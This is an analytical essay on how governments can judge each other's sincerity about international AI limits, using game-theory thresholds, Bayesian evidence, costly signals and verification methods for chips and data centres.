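Aumann's stag hunt gives a way to calculate how confident a government should be. If the other side cooperates, cooperating pays 9 and defecting pays 8. If it defects, they pay 0 and 7. If p is the probability that the other side will cooperate, then cooperating is worth 9p on average and defecting is worth 8p + 7(1 − p). Cooperating is the better choice when:

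9p > 8p + 7(1 − p), which gives p > 7/8, or 87.5%

The threshold is high because the two possible mistakes have very different prices. Trusting a defector costs 7, and turning away a cooperator costs only 1. More generally:

threshold = loss from trusting a defector ÷ (that loss + gain from trusting a cooperator)

If a lone cooperator ended up with 5 instead of 0, the loss would be 2 and the threshold would fall to 67%.

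The threshold falls when a government can find out that it was wrong and stop. Suppose the loss of 7 and the gain of 1 are spread evenly over a ten-month pause. A government that can spot cheating after one month and leave would lose only 0.7 but still gain the full 1 from an honest partner, so its threshold is 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or 41%. Making a step smaller does not by itself lower the threshold. A pause with a tenth of the gains and a tenth of the losses still needs 87.5% confidence, though a country can survive the smaller loss if it guesses wrong.

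| Time needed to detect cheating and leave | Loss if the partner cheats | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.35 | 26% |
| One month | 0.7 | 41% |
| Three months | 2.1 | 68% |
| Six months | 4.2 | 81% |
| No way out for ten months | 7 | 87.5% |

These figures assume that a state that intends to cheat does so at once, unlike the patient hostile state in Kydd's model. The incident channel reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) is near the top of the table because either government could stop using it within a day and lose very little.

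The threshold also depends on how dangerous the race itself is. Suppose a player who defects risks a catastrophe that wipes out its whole payoff. If that risk is 10%, the threshold for a pause with no way out falls from 87.5% to 78%, and if it is 25%, the threshold falls to 64%. Two governments with identical evidence about a rival can therefore reasonably make different choices if they disagree about the danger. Outsiders also have a reason to care whether a government means its warnings, because a government that expects a catastrophe needs less trust in others before it will cooperate.

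The amount of evidence needed can also rise during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower gets most of its early progress from the leader's ideas, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and a follower that secretly restarted after two years would catch up in less than six months. With less time to respond, the leader needs more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan calls the numbers illustrative. Even 32 months is much shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting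 group, has proposed.

When an agreement is easy to leave, governments are more willing to sign it, but a partner's signature is less reassuring because the partner can leave too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments will probably prefer agreements they can leave, since their views of AI's risks may change quickly, and that an agreement with no plausible exit is more likely to end in a violation.

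### Adding up the evidence

In the earlier invented example, a government's declaration of support for international limits raised an outsider's estimate of the chance that it was willing from 30% to 39%. Suppose the government then accepts intrusive inspection, which 50% of willing governments would do and 5% of unwilling ones. Of 1,000 such governments, 300 are willing, 270 of those make the declaration, and 135 of those also accept inspection. Of the 700 unwilling governments, 420 make the declaration and 21 of those also accept inspection. So 156 governments do both, and 135 of them, or about 87%, are willing. That is just short of the 87.5% needed for a pause with no way out.

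Nobody has measured these shares, and the estimate is sensitive to them. If 8% rather than 5% of unwilling governments would accept inspectors, the estimate drops to 80%. If a government refused inspection, the estimate would fall from 39% to 25%. This drop is modest because half of the willing governments would also refuse, to protect their secrets.

An outsider this close to the threshold will be tempted to look for one more piece of evidence, such as the government repeating its declaration at a second summit. The repeat would add little, because the same officials wrote both texts and nearly every government that made the first declaration would make the second. If 95% of the willing governments and 90% of the unwilling ones repeat it, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06 and the estimate stays at 87%. Counting the repeat at the full ratio of 1.5 would wrongly raise the estimate to 91%,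 well past the threshold.

An outsider can avoid double counting by asking how likely each new piece of evidence is among governments that have already produced the earlier ones. For example, an unwilling government that made the declaration may be running a careful deception, and may have prepared a clean site for inspectors. If that means 10% of such governments would accept inspection, rather than 5%, the estimate falls to 76%.

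A willing government may also fail to cooperate, because it can lose a vote or an election. The threshold applies to the chance that the other side cooperates. If willing governments follow through 90% of the time and unwilling ones never do, an 87% chance of willingness means a 78% chance of cooperation. If willing governments followed through only 80% of the time, even certainty that a government was sincere would not justify a pause with no way out.

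### What an outsider can look for

Seven kinds of evidence are available to a patient outsider without access to a government's secrets, though private messages usually reach the public late.

| Evidence | What it costs an insincere government | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets and staff | Money and experts it would rather use elsewhere | Relabel old spending, or fund a body with no powers |
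| Binding law | Rules that it needs a vote to remove | Write in exemptions, or don't enforce it |
| Irreversible acts | The capability it gives up | Destroy something obsolete, or keep a copy |
| Private messages that match public ones | Very little | Tell the same lie in both |
| Agreement across ministries | More people who must lie or stay ignorant | Keep most ministries ignorant |
| Restraint when it is expensive | Lost sales, or lost ground to a rival | Present an inability as a choice |
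| Consent to verification | Exposure of whatever it is hiding | Stage the site, or hide the programme elsewhere |

A budget is most informative when an outsider compares it with what the job requires. American leaders of both parties have described keeping advanced chips from rivals as vital. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a small Commerce Department agency, enforces the export rules, and the Trump administration asked Congress to give it $450 million for 2027. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think that even this would leave the agency short of resources, and they describe its technology as outdated. A request is also weaker evidence than an appropriation, since a president can ask for money while expecting Congress to refuse.

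How much a law shows about a government's position depends on whom it binds. Rules for companies show little about a government's own laboratories, and the EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems built solely for military use. Irreversible acts are harder to arrange for software than for missiles, because a government can publicly delete a model and keep a copy. Destroying chips or dismantling a data centre would be more convincing.

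A government that says the same thing in private as in public gives only weak evidence of honesty, but a mismatch is a useful warning. The same applies to agreement and disagreement between ministries. When the foreign ministry, the army and the budget office all describe a policy in the same way, someone has at least decided what the policy is. But the Soviet diplomats who defended the ban on biological weapons agreed with one another because almost none of them knew about the Soviet weapons programme. Agreement therefore counts only when it includes the officials who would run a forbidden project.

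Restraint that means giving up something valuable is probably the most persuasive evidence a government can offer without allowing inspections. Outsiders have to check that the government could have gone ahead. A country that can't buy enough chips to train a larger model may announce that it is pausing out of caution, much as the Soviet Union first paused nuclear tests just after finishing a series.

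How much weight a government's consent to verification deserves depends on how hard the inspection is to fool. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved filling a site with dummy servers, with real-looking labels and serial numbers, to replace machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A government could carry out this kind of deception better than smugglers could. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines run.

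### Four costly signals for AI

In a 2023 report for CSET, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's four kinds of costly signal to AI. A government ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing its AI models, because it would look bad if it skipped the tests. It sinks costs when it builds a large testing facility, since it can't get the money back. It takes on instalment costs when it agrees to years of accounting for how data centres use their chips. It pays a reducible cost when it invests in models whose workings people can interpret. The investment is expensive at first, but such models are easier to check and correct, so a government that goes on to use AI carefully recovers some of the expense.

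CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are accidental. Private companies lead most AI development, and a foreign government may read a company's product launch as a message from the state. The paper recommends that officials practise sending and reading signals in exercises with allies and rivals.

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of costly signal made a sender more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. However, Quek's theory mainly concerns threats, and promises of restraint may work differently.

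For advanced AI, the costs may have to be enormous. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that sunk and instalment costs would do little, because an aggressive government has more to gain from waiting than a restrained one and would accept those costs to avoid an attack while it built its lead. Tied hands would not help much either, since voters may not enforce such promises and a country with overwhelming power could ignore foreign critics. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as placing assets in escrow and forfeiting them if the promise is broken, but the assets would have to be worth more than the advantage from breaking it.

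They also point out that intentions can change once a government has the power in question, as Rosato argued about great powers in general. Yet they conclude that several imperfect measures together might reassure a rival enough. The rival doesn't need to be 87.5% sure of American restraint, only confident enough to think that attacking first would be worse, and it may also doubt that a decisive lead is possible.

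### What inspectors could check in an AI agreement

Research on verifying AI agreements has grown quickly since 2025. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates several types of agreement by whether governments could check them now and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
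| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The understandings between Trump and Xi are close to the types of agreement that are hardest to check. The one on an incident channel is closest to emergency detection, and the one on human control of military decisions concerns weapons. Armies won't let a rival examine the software in their drones, and even if they did, inspectors would lack a good test. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement can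 show in advance whether an AI system will do harm.

Chips are the easiest part of AI to check because they are physical and few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced ones, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines it needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore argues that governments could track nearly every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre. Avellar and Grunewald describe a way to check a chip's location afterwards, which they think is feasible within about a year. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

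Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They think further work could trace most of the rest, but that about a million would remain untraced.

Larger secret data centres are easier to find. One with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building. A program that searched satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government actively hid it.

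Research needs even less equipment. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), developers needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every group of eight chips in the world. But many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so a secret project trying to overtake everyone else would eventually need enough chips to attract attention.

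Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing what they are computing. To check, a developer could declare its computations and inspectors could rerun a sample on machines that both sides trust. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a mid-2026 post by an engineering company, describes a pilot of this on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo builds the technology and wants more funding for the field, but the pilot's small size suggests that much work remains. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such checks and publishes its successes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that checking every use of a finished model is especially hard because inspectors would need to know about every copy.

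Human sources can be used now, since whistleblower schemes and interviews need no new technology. Scher proposes large rewards, with asylum for informants and their families. An American scheme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that governments would probably sign a strict agreement only when fear of AI was widespread, and that some insiders would then want to talk.

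The historical record is less encouraging. A defector first exposed the Soviet germ programme 17 years after Moscow signed the ban on biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so. If AI systems do most of the research, as Scher expects, a secret project will also need fewer people, so there may be fewer who feel guilty and inform on it.

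*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, since every method has gaps. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress.

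Checks should be independent for the same reason that repeated declarations should be. Suppose each of three checks has a 50% chance of missing a hidden programme. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one programme in eight, and three clean results would raise the estimated probability that no programme exists from 39% to 84%. If whatever causes one check to miss a programme also causes the others to miss it, the estimate rises only to 56%. Whistleblower schemes and interviews are not fully independent, because both could miss a programme staffed only by loyal people.

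The remaining obstacle is that a government may fear that inspectors will learn its secrets. Harack and colleagues think tools that check a computation without revealing its contents could help. Suppose that, in the inspection example, such tools raised the share of willing governments that accept from 50% to 90%, while the share of unwilling ones that accept stayed at 5%. Acceptance would then raise the estimate from 39% to 92%, which is above the threshold, and refusal would lower it to 6%. Better privacy for the inspected government would therefore make both acceptance and refusal more informative. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, calls for the two countries to develop verification methods that both can trust. Such joint work requires little commitment from a government, which can leave at any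 time.

### Trusting a deceiver or rebuffing a partner

Of the 156 governments that made the declaration and accepted inspectors, 135 were willing to cooperate and 21 were deceivers. Using the stag-hunt payoffs, and assuming that willing governments always follow through, an outsider who trusted all 156 would gain 135 from the willing governments and lose 147 to the deceivers. Trusting none would avoid the loss to deceivers but turn away 135 good partners. If the outsider could detect cheating and leave within a month, that loss would shrink to about 15, and trusting all 156 would be clearly worthwhile.

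Even then, the outsider would reject most of the willing governments, because 30 of the original 300 never made the declaration and another 135 refused inspectors. Stricter standards would exclude more deceivers, but also more of the honest governments that have secrets to protect or a hostile neighbour.

Officials have a personal reason to fear trusting a deceiver more than rebuffing a willing partner. A deceiver's betrayal usually becomes public, and somebody takes the blame. Nobody may ever find out that a rebuffed partner was willing, because it arms itself in response and comes to look like the enemy that the sceptics described. In the unusual case of Iraq, officials distrusted its denial that it had weapons of mass destruction, and an invasion and a long search then proved the denial true. Officials are therefore likely to demand more evidence than their country's interests require.

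A bias toward distrusting rivals' stated positions does the most harm when the shared danger is large and a cautious first step is available. It does less harm when a rival asks a country to do something irreversible, such as give up a lead it could not rebuild. A government that applies the same standard of proof to every proposal will therefore be too trusting of some and too suspicious of others.

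### Insincere promises that bind later

A declaration by a government unwilling to act on it can cause confusion, but it may also change what that government does, because critics can hold the government to it. The political theorist Jon Elster called a related effect "the civilising force of hypocrisy", in which people who have to give respectable reasons in public may end up acting on them.

The usual example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Soviet leaders signed it mainly to get recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and in return accepted passages on human rights they did not intend to honour. The next year the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to report violations, citing the government's own signature as their authority. The police arrested Orlov in 1977, so the promise hardly restrained the state at first. But similar groups appeared elsewhere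 in the Soviet bloc, and Western governments repeatedly raised the text at meetings. Historians still argue about how much this contributed to the end of communist rule.

A public promise can also affect people inside a secret programme. Scher suggests that leaders should declare forbidden AI research a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. Even a leader who said this insincerely would make a secret project harder to run, because any engineer who reported it could quote the leader. As a precedent, Scher cites a 1973 order in which CIA director James Schlesinger told employees to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter. The replies filled hundreds of pages and helped cause a public scandal after a newspaper learned of some of them.

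Public criticism can hold leaders to a stated position only where critics can see a breach and are able to speak about it. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which found that audience costs, the political penalties for breaking a public commitment, can make assurances credible. Yoder cites other experiments in which these penalties were weak or absent. An American president who let AI direct a major attack might face questions in Congress about what he agreed with Xi. A Chinese leader would face few such questions at home, and neither leader would face any if the system stayed secret.

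Pressure from critics matters most when trust is low. The government that has only made a declaration has a 39% chance of being willing to cooperate. If willing governments follow through 90% of the time and unwilling ones never do, the chance of cooperation is 35%. If pressure from critics makes unwilling governments comply 20% of the time, the chance rises to 47%, which is enough for a step that an outsider can leave within a month. But critics need something definite to quote, and a government that foresees this will try to keep its promises vague. Precise wording is therefore worth bargaining for, even with a government that outsiders distrust.
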